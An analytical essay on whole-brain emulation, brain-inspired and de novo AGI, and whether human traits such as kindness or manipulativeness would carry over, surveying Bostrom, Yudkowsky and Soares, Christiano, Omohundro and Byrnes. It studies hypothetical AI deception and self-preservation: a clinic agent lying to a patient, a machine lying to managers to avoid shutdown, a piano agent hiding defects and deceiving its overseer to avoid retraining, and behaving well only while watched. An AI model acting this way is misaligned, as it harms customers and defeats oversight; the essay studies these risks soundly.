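# Whole-Brain Emulation, Artificial General Intelligence Not Modelled on the Brain, and Whether Human Traits Would Carry Over

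## The routes to a thinking machine, and the ways a human trait could enter one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. Writers on the subject sort the ways of building one by how much each takes from the human brain. Whole-brain emulation would copy one person's brain into software. Brain-inspired AGI would reuse principles learned from brains without copying any particular brain, and de novo AGI would be engineered without trying to follow the brain. The route affects what the machine would want. Anyone who expects a thinking machine to be kind or manipulative, as people often are, is relying on some account of how it would acquire that trait, usually without saying so.

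### From copied brains to original designs

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the most literal route. Engineers would scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model of it, called an emulation, that is faithful enough to behave essentially as the original did when run. Bostrom (2014) gives the steps in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*. Engineers would freeze the brain or turn it into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices, and image them with an array of microscopes. Image-recognition software would then recover the map of neural connections, and engineers would combine that map with models of how each type of neuron works. He thinks this would take very sophisticated technology but no deep theoretical breakthrough.

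*Emulation* is a stricter word than *simulation*. A simulation matches what the original does. An emulation matches it by running the same internal causes. Sandberg and Bostrom also put this formally. Let x(t) be the state of the original system at time t, I its input and O its output, with

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The rule f maps each state to the next, and g maps a state to visible output. A second system, with its own state X and its own rules F and G, simulates the original if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the original only if F = f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and very plausibly chaotic, so in practice the two researchers accept a weaker standard, under which a copy may diverge from its original if it stays within the range of what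 the original might have done under the same noise.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) keeps the distinction and illustrates it with a diary. A language model (a neural network that learns to predict human text) trained on one person's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions convincingly. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will most likely make something up, because a diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The same should be true of character. The diary model could sound as kind as the diarist without containing anything that corresponds to whatever made the diarist kind.

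Brain-inspired AGI, also called "neuromorphic" or "brain-like" AGI, copies less of the brain than whole-brain emulation does. *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* defines it as an AGI algorithm using principles of learning and cognition similar to the brain's. Some of those principles are already familiar. Bostrom mentions that the brain is a neural network, learns by reinforcement (roughly, doing more of what brought reward) and handles perception in a hierarchy. With a few more principles, programmers might be able to build a working system while ignoring most of the biological detail.

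In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence*, Eth (2017) says that brain-inspired AGI needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more understanding of details. People who emulate a brain could therefore carry over its owner's temper or tenderness without knowing where in the brain either is located. People who borrow principles from the brain get what they chose to borrow and whatever comes with it, and it isn't obvious that sympathy comes with a brain-like way of learning.

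A simulated generic brain, which models a working human brain but not any particular person's, falls between emulation and brain-inspired AGI. Eth places it there, and Sandberg and Bostrom include it in their success criteria. A "species generic" emulation produces the full range of behaviour and learning typical of humans. An "individual" emulation also retains most of one person's memories and skills, and its activity resembles that person's brain more than any other. A generic brain would presumably have whatever sympathy and guile humans share, but not the kindness that a particular person developed over decades.

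Engineers might end up near this middle ground without aiming for it. Bostrom thinks we would probably develop cruder technology that produces a distorted, only roughly human mind before technology good enough to preserve a person's beliefs, desires and personality. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a study guide to his book *Superintelligence*, adds that an inexact copy of a brain might be able to do some human tasks but otherwise be alien.

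In de novo AGI, programmers devise the algorithms themselves instead of modelling them on the brain. In Bostrom's version, they might do this by working mathematically from first principles. He treats evolutionary search as a separate path, in which a computer breeds and selects programs, using a lot of hardware and relatively little insight. On the question of human traits, evolutionary search belongs with de novo AGI because it doesn't copy a brain either.

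Today's language models fit none of these categories neatly. They are nowhere near emulations. Typical artificial neural networks have a single type of neuron and do not model time, so they sit at the lowest level for both cell variety and timing on the scales that Zanichelli and colleagues use to grade brain models. "Brain-inspired" fits a little, because artificial neural networks originally borrowed loosely from neuroscience, but the label misses most of what is human about these systems. "De novo" describes their design, which is not copied from a human brain, but not their training data, which consist largely of things that people wrote.

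### Motive, capacity and behaviour

Calling a machine manipulative conflates its motives, capacities and behaviour. A *motive* is something a system wants for its own sake, a *capacity* is something it is able to do, and *behaviour* is what others see it do. Manipulation takes a capacity for working out what another person believes and how a remark would change it. A nurse calming a frightened child uses much the same capacity as a swindler calming an investor. Their motives differ, but their behaviour may look the same for quite a while. The same distinctions apply to kindness, since someone can notice distress and know exactly what would relieve it without caring whether it stops.

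*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes the philosophical case for separating motive from capacity. Bostrom defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and argues that such skill could serve almost any final goal. He also distinguishes what an agent values intrinsically from what it values as a means. A machine might place no intrinsic value on its own survival and still protect itself because it must survive to finish a task. Similarly, he remarks that hardly anyone has a drive to fill out a tax return, though most people have good reason to. An agent can therefore lie often without having a taste for lying, or be steadily helpful without being kind.

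Bostrom adds a qualification, suggesting that motives may need to be functionally integrated with the way an agent makes decisions for the agent to "have" them. On that view, a machine can fluently describe concern for people without having that motive, if what it says never affects its choices.

### Design, inheritance, usefulness and reading

If a machine's intelligence doesn't determine its goals, we need another basis for predicting its motives. Bostrom warns against assuming that it will resemble us, and notes how readily people say that a car didn't want to start. He offers three better grounds for prediction.

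One way to predict a machine's goals is through design competence. If the builders can give the machine a stable goal, then outsiders who know who the builders are and what they want can predict that goal before the machine exists. That condition may be hard to meet. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible without being easy to build.

Inheritance applies where engineers create the machine directly from a human template, as in a high-fidelity emulation. The copy might then have the template's motives, and might keep some of them even after enhancement made it far more intelligent than the original. He urges caution here too, because the goals could become corrupted during the copying or in later operation and enhancement. Eth relies on inheritance when he expects an emulation to contain compassion if the person had some, but the same method could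 just as successfully copy a manipulative person.

A machine might also share a human trait for convergent instrumental reasons, meaning that agents with very different final goals would find some of the same means useful. An observer can therefore guess at the means while knowing little about the goal. According to Bostrom, this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, since a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise what would serve its goal. It predicts the kinds of things an agent will seek but not its specific actions. Bostrom's categories include self-preservation and resource acquisition but not deception. Deception still fits the pattern, because misleading someone who would otherwise interfere is useful for many goals.

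A machine could also pick up human traits by reading. In *The Persona Selection Model*, published by the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that a language model learns to simulate many characters, or personas, during pre-training, the stage at which it learns to predict text, and that later training draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. The forum version includes real people and fictional ones among the sources of these characters. It also notes that AI assistants often appear to express frustration when they struggle with a task, though nobody explicitly trained them to.

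Deliberate design also plays some part. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a shorter account of the same idea, acknowledges that the company trains its assistant, Claude, to converse and to respond warmly. But Claude also once promised the company's staff that it would bring them snacks in person, wearing a blazer and tie, and it seems unlikely that anyone designed it to do so.

Learning from human data should therefore count as a fourth way for human traits to enter a machine, separate from inheritance, because it transmits different things. An emulation would copy the mechanisms behind one person's behaviour, including dispositions the person never had occasion to show. Text contains what people wrote down, which includes both generous and dishonest behaviour, some of it real and some invented. A model trained on many accounts of manipulators has had ample opportunity to acquire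 the capacity to manipulate. Whether it also acquires the motive would depend on which character later training draws out, and on whether that character's desires actually guide the system's choices. The persona account is a proposal with some supporting evidence, and it comes from a company that builds these systems.

### One lie, four explanations

Suppose a clinic has a machine answer its phone and scores it by how many calls it closes without a nurse. A frightened patient waiting for a scan result rings for the third time in a day. The machine tells her that the doctor has looked at the scan and isn't worried, though no doctor has looked at it. The lie calms her and she stops ringing, which also improves the machine's score, so the behaviour by itself could be taken for either manipulation or misguided kindness.

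| Why the machine lied | What it would do next | What would point to this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Design: its builders gave it a goal or rule that calls for such reassurance | Reassure every caller whom the goal or rule covers, pleasant or rude, and tell the truth wherever the builders required it | The builders change the goal or rule, and the lying changes to match |
| Inheritance: it is an emulation of a receptionist who told comforting lies | Lie to the callers she would have lied to and be frank with the rest, even at some cost to its score | An emulation of somebody else, at the same desk with the same scoring, behaves differently |
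| Convergent instrumental reasons: the lie was a useful means | Lie to anyone, the clinic's auditors included, when lying helps, and stop when honesty works better | The lying rises and falls with the payoff, and turns up in machines with unrelated goals |
| Learning from human data: it produced what a person in that scene might say | Tell other human-sounding untruths, some of them useless, such as having had the same scan itself | The stakes stay fixed, the wording or the assigned role changes, and the lying changes too |

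The easiest experiment removes the reward for lying. Suppose the clinic stops counting calls and tells the machine. If the machine lied only to get a better score, it no longer has a reason to. The emulated receptionist would go on comforting people if she cared about comforting them. A language model might also go on, because the conversation still reads like the kind in which people say soothing things. Changing the wording would help to separate those two cases. If the same patient's question were put in the flat language of an official form, a model that was following the style of the conversation may drop the reassurance, while a kind receptionist would probably still notice that the patient was frightened. People respond to wording too, so the difference would be one of degree. What the machine does after the call would be a more direct sign of kindness, since a machine that cared about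 the patient would have some reason to find the doctor.

Design and instrumental reasons are harder to distinguish, because an instrumental reason always serves some goal, and the builders may have chosen that goal. In the example, the clinic's own scoring rewarded the lie, so the machine could have lied for purely instrumental reasons while pursuing the goal its designers gave it. Researchers could test the two explanations by giving similar machines unrelated goals, such as ordering supplies or scheduling ambulances, and putting each in a situation where lying would help. If all of them lie, the particular goal explains little. If the builders wanted an honest machine and got this one, their intentions are no further help in predicting its behaviour, because they lacked the competence to carry them out.

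Researchers can test whether an emulation inherited a trait by comparing it with the person who was scanned. As with the unrecorded childhood memory, they could present both the emulation and the receptionist with a situation about which she left no record. One mismatch would prove little, since Sandberg and Bostrom allow for some noise, but a pattern across many choices would be evidence. A language model has no human template to consult or exchange, so the nearest equivalent is to vary the training data and compare similar systems trained with and without human examples of deceit.

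More than one of these explanations can be true at once. An emulation of a cunning person would inherit that person's motives and would also find lying useful. A persona learned from text could become more deceptive if later training rewarded it for closing calls.

A further difficulty with all of these experiments is that the machine may notice them. Bostrom points out that an agent which cooperates for instrumental reasons will stop once something else serves its goal better. A machine that recognised the missing payoff as a test could tell the truth until the test was over, and would look just like one that had lost its reason to lie. To rule that out, researchers would need either to observe choices the machine makes when it has no reason to suspect an observer, or to find evidence about the internal process that produces its choices.

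## Arguments from the nature of intelligence

Many people expect an intelligent machine to share some human motives simply because it is intelligent. The best-known argument against this comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. In a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argues that we know only one kind of powerful intelligence, our own, and mistake its peculiarities for features of intelligence in general.

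### The space of possible minds

Yudkowsky starts from how alike people are. If an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene, only one individual in 1,024 would have all ten. Natural selection can't build complex adaptations from rare genes, so nearly every member of a sexually reproducing species ends up with the same ones. People differ in temperament, but every known culture has joy, anger, fear and disgust.

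Because of this shared design, our ancestors could predict one another by imagining themselves in each other's place. People also do this with minds that aren't human, usually without noticing. Yudkowsky cites an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996) in which participants said they believed God could be in several places at once, but retold stories about God as if he were in one place doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories with a superintelligent computer called Uncomp in place of God, and humanised it too, though less strongly.

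A strong feeling that an intelligent machine would resent us, or come to love us, is therefore poor evidence that it would. In *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, Yudkowsky draws a map of possible minds on which all humans fit in a tiny dot. The region around the dot contains enhanced minds that we would still recognise as people, and the region around that contains whatever those people might grow into. The rest of the map is open to artificial intelligence. He suggests that two AI designs might have less in common than a person has with a petunia.

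Even if human minds occupy a tiny region of the space of possible minds, a machine could still be likely to fall within it if the process that builds the machine favours that region. Most possible strings of letters are gibberish, but most books aren't, because writers don't pick letters at random. Whole-brain emulation would deliberately copy a mind from the human region, and training on human writing may also favour it. The argument that human traits are unlikely because this region is small is therefore strongest for de novo AGI.

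Tyler argues in *Against Whole Brain Emulation* that engineers seldom copy organisms closely, which is a reason to expect that they won't build artificial intelligence by emulating the brain. The Hoover Dam was not copied from a beaver dam, and submarines do not look much like fish. Aeroplanes do have wings, because wings are a good way of getting lift, but they don't have feathers. An engineered mind might likewise have the human traits that its work requires and lack the others. Much of the dispute over manipulativeness and kindness is about which of these traits the work would require.

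### What orthogonality establishes

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that intelligence could serve almost any final goal. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, give a short argument for it in *Orthogonality*, a page of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family can work out how to make them efficiently without caring about cubes. Another mind could use the same calculations to make cubes for their own sake. Learning that people find cubes pointless would give that mind no reason to stop, and it could know enough about ethics to pass a written exam and still keep making them.

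Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* describes a case in which the thesis would be false. Suppose that wanting paperclips for their own sake required an agent to avoid thinking clearly about itself, in case it noticed how pointless paperclips were. An agent making paperclips for pay wouldn't need to avoid this, so it could be more intelligent than one that sincerely wanted them. The philosopher Stuart Armstrong defends a narrower version of the thesis, arguing that agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, in theory and as physical systems, and that anyone able to build a human-level AI could give it any of an extremely broad range of goals.

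Some moral realists would object that there are moral facts and that anybody who fully understood them would be moved to act on them, so enough intelligence would make a mind decent. The example of the cube-making mind is meant to show that a mind can understand ethics without caring about it, but it partly assumes the point in dispute, since these realists would deny that such a mind fully understands ethics. Still, they have to explain why some people know exactly what their victims feel and aren't moved by it.

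A different objection is that reasoning, emotion and desire may be too entangled to separate, at least in anything about as intelligent as a person. If so, some combinations of goal and intelligence might be possible in principle but very hard to build. Mitchell (2019), in *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*, complains more generally that the whole discussion relies on flawed intuitions about the nature of intelligence.

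People most often overuse the orthogonality thesis by treating what is possible as likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that some writers defend the modest claim that intelligence and motives *can* vary independently, then rely on the much stronger claim that we should expect almost no relationship between them. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge the distinction. They write that the thesis doesn't imply anything about how hard any particular goal is to instil, and they argue separately that current training methods tend to produce strange, unintended preferences. Orthogonality therefore rules out inferring from intelligence alone that a system will be kind, or that it will be power-hungry, but it doesn't give the probability of either.

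### Opposite conclusions from the same premise

In *We're told to fear robots*, an extract from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues against fear of AI on the grounds that intelligence is separate from motive. He says the fear treats intelligence as a wish-granting potion and owes something to Nietzsche's will to power. If the urge to dominate isn't part of intelligence, we have no reason to expect it in a machine.

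In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Zador argue that intelligence does not generate a drive to dominate, any more than horns do. They say we associate the two because our ancestors were often violent primates, among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank and reproduce. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males frequently fight for dominance. LeCun and Zador conclude that dominance-seeking correlates better with testosterone than with intelligence. They add that because AI systems never went through natural selection, they had no need to evolve a survival instinct, and their intelligence can serve whatever goals we set.

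The elephant example is good evidence that dominance and intelligence can vary separately. But LeCun and Zador also claim that robots will remain under our command, which depends on people succeeding in setting a machine's goals, and the example doesn't show that they will.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the same reasoning to kindness. In *Human Values Are Contingent*, another page of the supplement, they ask why you wince when someone else drops a rock on their toe. They guess that early humans, who needed to tell friends from enemies, predicted others by simulating them with their own brains, and came to feel some of what they simulated. A machine that doesn't start with a humanlike brain can't predict people this way. It has to learn about human pain as a fact about something unlike itself, which it can do without wincing.

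In both cases, humans have the trait because of how they evolved, and a machine with a different history has no particular reason to have it. If this is true of the urge to dominate, it is also a reason to doubt that a machine would be kind. LeCun and Zador could reply that they never relied on machine kindness, only on obedience. Yudkowsky and Soares expect neither kindness nor obedience. According to Hiscott's (2025) *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, their main claim is that building superhuman AI will, by default, end with people losing control of it.

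### How manipulation could pay without any urge to dominate

The standard answer to Pinker, LeCun and Zador is that a machine could seek power without having an urge for it. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that goal-seeking systems would tend to protect themselves, keep their goals from being changed, acquire resources and improve themselves, unless their designers counteracted these tendencies. He called these tendencies drives, but they don't require hunger or ambition. A planner would do these things because they help it achieve its other goals. Bostrom later called this instrumental convergence.

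Manipulation follows from this in a few steps. Suppose a machine makes titanium cubes and its managers will probably switch it off if they learn how much electricity it uses. It will make *G* more cubes if it stays on and none if it doesn't. The managers stop it with probability *p* if it reports honestly and with probability *q* if it lies, and lying takes effort worth *c* cubes. The machine can expect (1 − *p*)*G* cubes from honesty and (1 − *q*)*G* − *c* from lying, so lying produces more cubes whenever

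(*p* − *q*)*G* > *c*.

The machine doesn't have to enjoy deceiving anyone or care about its own survival. The calculation would be the same if *G* stood for patients cured or invoices processed. People can obstruct almost any project, and they decide whether to do so based on what they believe, so changing their beliefs is useful for almost any goal. Frightening or flattering them would also be useful under the same conditions.

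A capable machine would probably be socially skilled too. Yudkowsky complains that the word "intelligence" makes people think of chess and mathematics, when social skill also comes from the brain. LeCun and Zador remark that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. Yudkowsky had already answered a similar point by comparing species instead of individuals, noting that chimpanzees do not become chief executives. Small differences in intelligence between humans may be a poor guide to the effects of a much larger difference.

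The convergence argument also has weaknesses. The inequality assumes a machine that plans ahead and wants as much as possible of something in the world. A system that only wanted to answer the current question well, and didn't care what happened afterwards, would gain much less from staying switched on. Builders could also make lying less worthwhile. Good auditing would push *q* up towards *p*, or even above it if managers were more likely to shut down a machine they caught lying. A machine that valued honesty for its own sake would count every lie as a loss, which amounts to a large *c*. LeCun and Zador mention Isaac Asimov's fictional First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human, as an early recognition that people could choose a machine's goals. Orthogonality doesn't establish that engineers can reliably install such a rule.

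Another weakness is that "useful for almost any goal" is a claim about possible goals in general, much as the map of minds is about possible minds, but engineers don't pick goals at random. I doubt this helps the optimists much in practice, because companies want machines that finish long tasks and make money, and human interference can easily frustrate such goals.

### Whether kindness pays as well

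If manipulation is useful for so many goals, kindness might be too. Game theory gives this hope some support. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets *R* if both cooperate and a smaller amount, *P*, if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater gets *T*, which is more than *R*, and the cooperator gets the least of all. In a single round, a player always gets more by cheating, whatever the other player does.

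Now suppose that the players meet indefinitely, that each values a payoff one round away at a fraction *δ* of its present value, and that one act of cheating ends cooperation for good. Steady cooperation is worth *R*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating now is worth *T* + *δP*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation pays at least as well when

*δ* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with *T* = 5, *R* = 3 and *P* = 1, cooperation can last only if players value the next round at least half as much as the present one. Reputation can also give them reason to cooperate with strangers, because someone who cheats one partner may lose others who hear about it. A machine whose only goal was cubes could therefore keep its promises to people for years.

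The same formula shows when the machine would stop cooperating. If it became powerful enough to lose little from a breakdown in cooperation with humans, its own *P* would rise. At *P* = 2.5 it would need a *δ* of at least 0.8, and once *P* reached 3, no *δ* below 1 would be enough. Reputation also depends on other people finding out, so it rewards a machine for looking trustworthy and doesn't discourage undetected lies.

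Neither result gives the machine a motive. But a manipulative machine can do harm without liking manipulation, whereas the kindness people hope for has to last after it stops benefiting the machine. Repeated games don't produce the niceness that *Being nicer than Clippy* describes, which is giving other agents' values some intrinsic weight, so that someone's wish not to die is itself a reason not to kill them.

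Humans do seem to have moved from useful cooperation to real concern for others. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this happened because our ancestors needed allies before they could explicitly calculate each alliance's value, so evolution gave them feelings, which spread beyond the people who could repay them. Aliens that were better at arithmetic might have evolved exact instincts about kinship instead. Yudkowsky and Soares also credit Christian universalism with helping to end most slavery, and doubt that a different species would have responded to the same ideas in the same way. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares similarly argues that many things other than compassion could have served the same purpose for our ancestors.

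### The Soares–Christiano exchange

In 2023 Soares and Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, argued about whether an AI that had taken control might still care very slightly about humans. *But why would the AI kill us?* (Soares, 2023) had addressed the narrower question of what a completely indifferent AI would do. Soares answered that it would kill us because living things contain usable energy, capturing the Sun's output would freeze the Earth, and surviving humans might build a rival superintelligence.

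Christiano replied in the comments that sparing humanity would take very little of the AI's resources. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth more resources, and that keeping the Earth habitable might delay it by about a month, so even a faint preference for sparing people would be enough. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he thought that most people and societies would be willing to spend far more than that on all sorts of goals, such as preserving the environment, respecting gods they doubt exist and treating fictional characters well.

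He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at around 50 per cent. His main reasons were that AI systems fighting one another might seize resources in a hurry, that a weak AI might carry out threats to make people back down, and that an AI might dislike us or want something incompatible with human survival. These reasons had little to do with indifference. Soares said that he hadn't thought much about these scenarios and considered it moderately likely that an AI would care a little about something *resembling* humans. He expected such an AI to build an improved imitation of us, which he didn't count as letting us live.

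The argument continued under another of Soares's posts, *Cosmopolitan values don’t come free*, where Christiano used "kindness" in a restricted sense, to mean caring whether existing weak creatures get what they want. Humans have some of it, and they are the only minds of this kind we have observed. He granted that one example is thin evidence, but thought it better than a guess about what minds in general are like. In response to the list of accidents behind human kindness, he argued that if ten separate accidents each made us somewhat kinder, other minds would probably have some helpful accidents of their own. He added that AI developers train systems to imitate people, who are often kind, and reward the systems for appearing kind, which looks at least as promising as what evolution did.

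The strength of this reply depends on how the causes of kindness combine. Suppose there are ten, and each independently has an even chance of appearing in a given mind. If kindness needs all ten, it appears in one mind in 1,024, like Yudkowsky's ten-gene adaptation. If each cause adds a little kindness on its own, about 95 per cent of minds will have at least three of them. Christiano assumed that the causes roughly add up, while Soares's emphasis on the details of human brains suggests that several parts have to fit together. Neither could settle this from the definition of intelligence, because the answer depends on how kindness works.

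Christiano found one opposing argument compelling. Evolution shaped our motives while our ancestors were not very clever, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes more capable, so training could remove any kindness it had. He added that this would happen only if kindness put the system at a disadvantage during training.

Soares's main reply was that there are too many ways to care about people. An AI might grant people's wishes and let them ruin themselves, or it might "improve" them first. He suspected that humans who met a young alien civilisation would be tempted to teach it the meaning of friendship instead of giving it what it wanted. Christiano thought this made helping sound harder than it is, because ordinary people would try something else if they found that their help horrified the recipients. During the discussion, Soares moved somewhat towards thinking that an AI with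 stray preferences might warp humans instead of killing them.

Other participants raised two problems that apply to any machine that picks up small amounts of human traits. One asked why an AI that could have a trillionth part of kindness couldn't also have a trillionth part of enjoying power over others or an enemy's suffering. Christiano agreed that an AI might well care about us in ways we wouldn't like, and said he was disputing only the claim that it would be completely indifferent. Another participant expected the AI to lose its kindness as it reflected on its values and revised them. Someone else answered that an AI with any kindness at all would avoid revisions whose results it could foresee and would find horrifying. That answer works only if the AI can foresee the results, and a series of individually reasonable changes might still produce values it would have rejected at the start.

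In September 2024 a forum post, *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"*, described the disagreement as unresolved and asked for better arguments. One reply suggested that competition would overwhelm small kindnesses, and asked how many of your children would have to face starvation before you killed a dog for meat. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from the supplement to their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares still hold that caring in the right way is a narrow target. They point out that an AI that valued "free people getting what they want" might count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous animals on Earth.

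## Arguments from the origin of human motives in the brain

Soares and Christiano disagreed about how likely other minds are to be kind, and neither had a detailed account of how kindness works in people. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, has spent several years trying to develop one. Some of his colleagues there are trying to build brain-like AGI. Byrnes traces all human motives to a small part of the brain and most of human intelligence to the rest. If he is right, engineers could copy the intelligence without the motives, and he expects them to do so.

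### The learning and steering subsystems

In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*, Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90 per cent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, amygdala, striatum and cerebellum. Its learning rules and large-scale layout are innate, but its adjustable connections start out random, so it produces useless outputs at first, such as twitches, and improves only with experience.

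The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, doesn't learn from scratch. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (Byrnes, 2024) locates the innate drives there, including those that make pain bad and eating when hungry good. It describes these drives as working roughly like a reward function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is for a learning system. On this account, the cortex runs vaguely similar learning algorithms in squirrels and people, and a squirrel learns to bury nuts because its brainstem rewards doing so.

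Each subsystem also needs its own senses. A dark shape that grows in the upper part of a mouse's view often means a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and makes the mouse run. The visual cortex couldn't serve as this detector because it learns its patterns during the animal's life, so no gene can specify in advance which of its neurons will respond to birds. The same difficulty arises with kindness.

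Byrnes gives several reasons for tracing every motive, including compassion and the desire for justice, to the steering subsystem. One is based on MuZero, a program that learns to play games by planning and reinforcement. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes writes that if MuZero's reward were always zero, it would produce random outputs forever and would never start fighting for justice. He also appeals to Hume's law, the philosophical claim that statements about what is the case never by themselves imply what ought to be. On this view, a cortex that only learned to predict its sensory inputs would learn many facts but have no desires.

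Researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that coordinate aggression, and others that coordinate parenting and sociability. In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, Byrnes compares these cells with a group of hunger neurons that make an underfed animal feel hungry, reward its cortex for getting food, and lower its fertility and sensitivity to pain. He expects similar small circuits to underlie the human wish to be liked.

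MuZero shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but it doesn't show where the human brain produces its own. The rodent studies do provide evidence about location, but a mouse looking after its pups is very different from a person objecting to an unfair law. Some researchers reject the idea that the cortex starts blank. Byrnes lists Pinker and the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby among those likely to disagree strongly, because they think evolution built specialised modules into the cortex. If they are right, engineers who copied the cortex closely might unintentionally copy some of the mechanisms behind human social behaviour.

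### Drives that engineers would keep, skip or invent

Byrnes sorts possible drives into three categories. The first contains the drives a brain needs to become intelligent. Curiosity is his main candidate, because a system that begins with no knowledge needs some reward for exploring. Later it can look for information because information has proved useful. He suspects that a system may also need a drive to pay attention to people, language or technology, because with curiosity alone it might spend forever finding patterns in the clouds.

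The second category contains every other human drive, from hunger and disgust to awe and the fear of spiders. Byrnes puts the social instincts here, including those behind sympathy, guilt and jealousy, mainly because some highly capable people seem to lack several of them. This claim depends on evidence from psychopathy and brain damage. The third category contains drives never found in nature, such as a drive to increase a company's bank balance or to invent a better solar cell.

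He expects developers to take the first category, add something from the third and skip the second. They want systems that impress people and make money, and neither requires sympathy. Nobody knows how the brain implements sympathy, whereas a reward for a rising bank balance is easy to program. That reward would work well as long as the system was too weak to borrow recklessly or hack the bank. The machine would learn in a brain-like way but have motives unlike those of any animal.

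This is partly a prediction about developers, and they could behave differently. Byrnes reports that many people, including some who want AI built as fast as possible, like the idea of an AGI with human-like social instincts. Not knowing how to build one may therefore be a bigger obstacle than lack of interest.

Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist and entrepreneur, also divides the brain in two but reaches the opposite conclusion about danger. As Byrnes paraphrases him, the cortex has no goals of its own and is as harmless as a map on a table, while greed and self-preservation come from the other part, which Hawkins isn't copying. Byrnes replies that nobody intends to build only a cortex. A machine that acts will also need something to steer it, and its safety depends on what that is. This seems right, and it applies equally to kindness, which a cortex alone would also lack.

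### An agent that wants knowledge and profit

Suppose a second-hand piano dealer installs a brain-inspired agent to talk to customers and set prices. The agent's only drives come from two rewards, one for learning to predict things it previously couldn't and one for profit.

Curiosity drives most of the agent's behaviour in the first few weeks. Pianos become fairly predictable once it knows their make and age, but customers don't, so it gets more reward from studying customers. It learns that people who ask about delivery have usually decided to buy, and that a father who keeps mentioning his daughter's exam is short of time. To predict customers better, it has to keep track of things it can't observe, such as what they want, fear and believe. It represents even their false beliefs because these help it make predictions, just as the humidity in the showroom does. The agent becomes quite good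 at predicting people, but nothing in its reward makes their feelings matter to it.

Then the agent happens to leave a cracked soundboard (the wooden panel that amplifies the strings) out of a piano's description. The piano sells for £2,000, but would have sold for £900 if the agent had disclosed the crack. The profit is larger than the agent predicted, so its learning algorithm raises the value of whatever led to the sale. Because the agent already has a model of customers' beliefs, it can work out that the buyer's ignorance raised the price. After that, it no longer has to discover lies by chance. If it can predict how a buyer would respond to hearing that the soundboard is cracked, it can also predict how they would respond to the false claim that a restorer checked it last spring.

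If the dealer paid £600 for the piano, honesty makes £300 and the lie makes £1,400. If the agent expects buyers to catch it one time in twenty, at a cost of £3,000 each time, lying makes £1,250 on average. Honesty would make more only if the chance of being caught were above about 37 per cent. The calculation is the same kind as the one for the titanium cubes, except that here the agent has learned its estimates from experience.

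The dealer would probably notice complaints and add a penalty for them. Byrnes calls this the usual agent debugging loop, in which programmers watch what a system does, switch it off, change the reward or training, and try again. He thinks it works well today and will keep working for some time. But a penalty for complaints also rewards the agent for talking unhappy customers out of complaining. A more capable agent would learn that the dealer's beliefs also affect its profits, because a dealer who discovered the lying would retrain it.

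Byrnes thinks deceiving the dealer at this point would be ordinary planning, like packing a lunch in case the cafeteria is closed. He doesn't extend this argument to language models because he thinks their abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people.

### How sympathy and approval might work

If the dealer wanted an agent that cared about customers, the programmers would have to connect a reward to knowledge the agent had taught itself. Byrnes illustrates the difficulty with human gossip. Suppose Jun tells you that Xiu thinks you're cute, and this makes you happy. Your cortex stores the news as one of a vast number of unlabelled patterns, such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823". The innate circuits that make you happy have no list of what each pattern means. This is a version of the symbol grounding problem, which is how internal symbols get connected to the things they stand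 for.

The problem also limits which innate drives are possible. Byrnes doubts that people have an innate drive for status itself, because status is too abstract for a genetically specified circuit to recognise. He thinks status-seeking develops from something simpler.

Byrnes's proposed solution begins with crude innate detectors for faces, human voices, ways of walking and soft touch. They can indicate that a person is present without identifying who it is. When you then think about what that person feels, your brain briefly reproduces something of the feeling, which Byrnes calls a transient empathetic simulation. The steering subsystem can respond to this without a definition of "cute", because it already deals with your own feelings.

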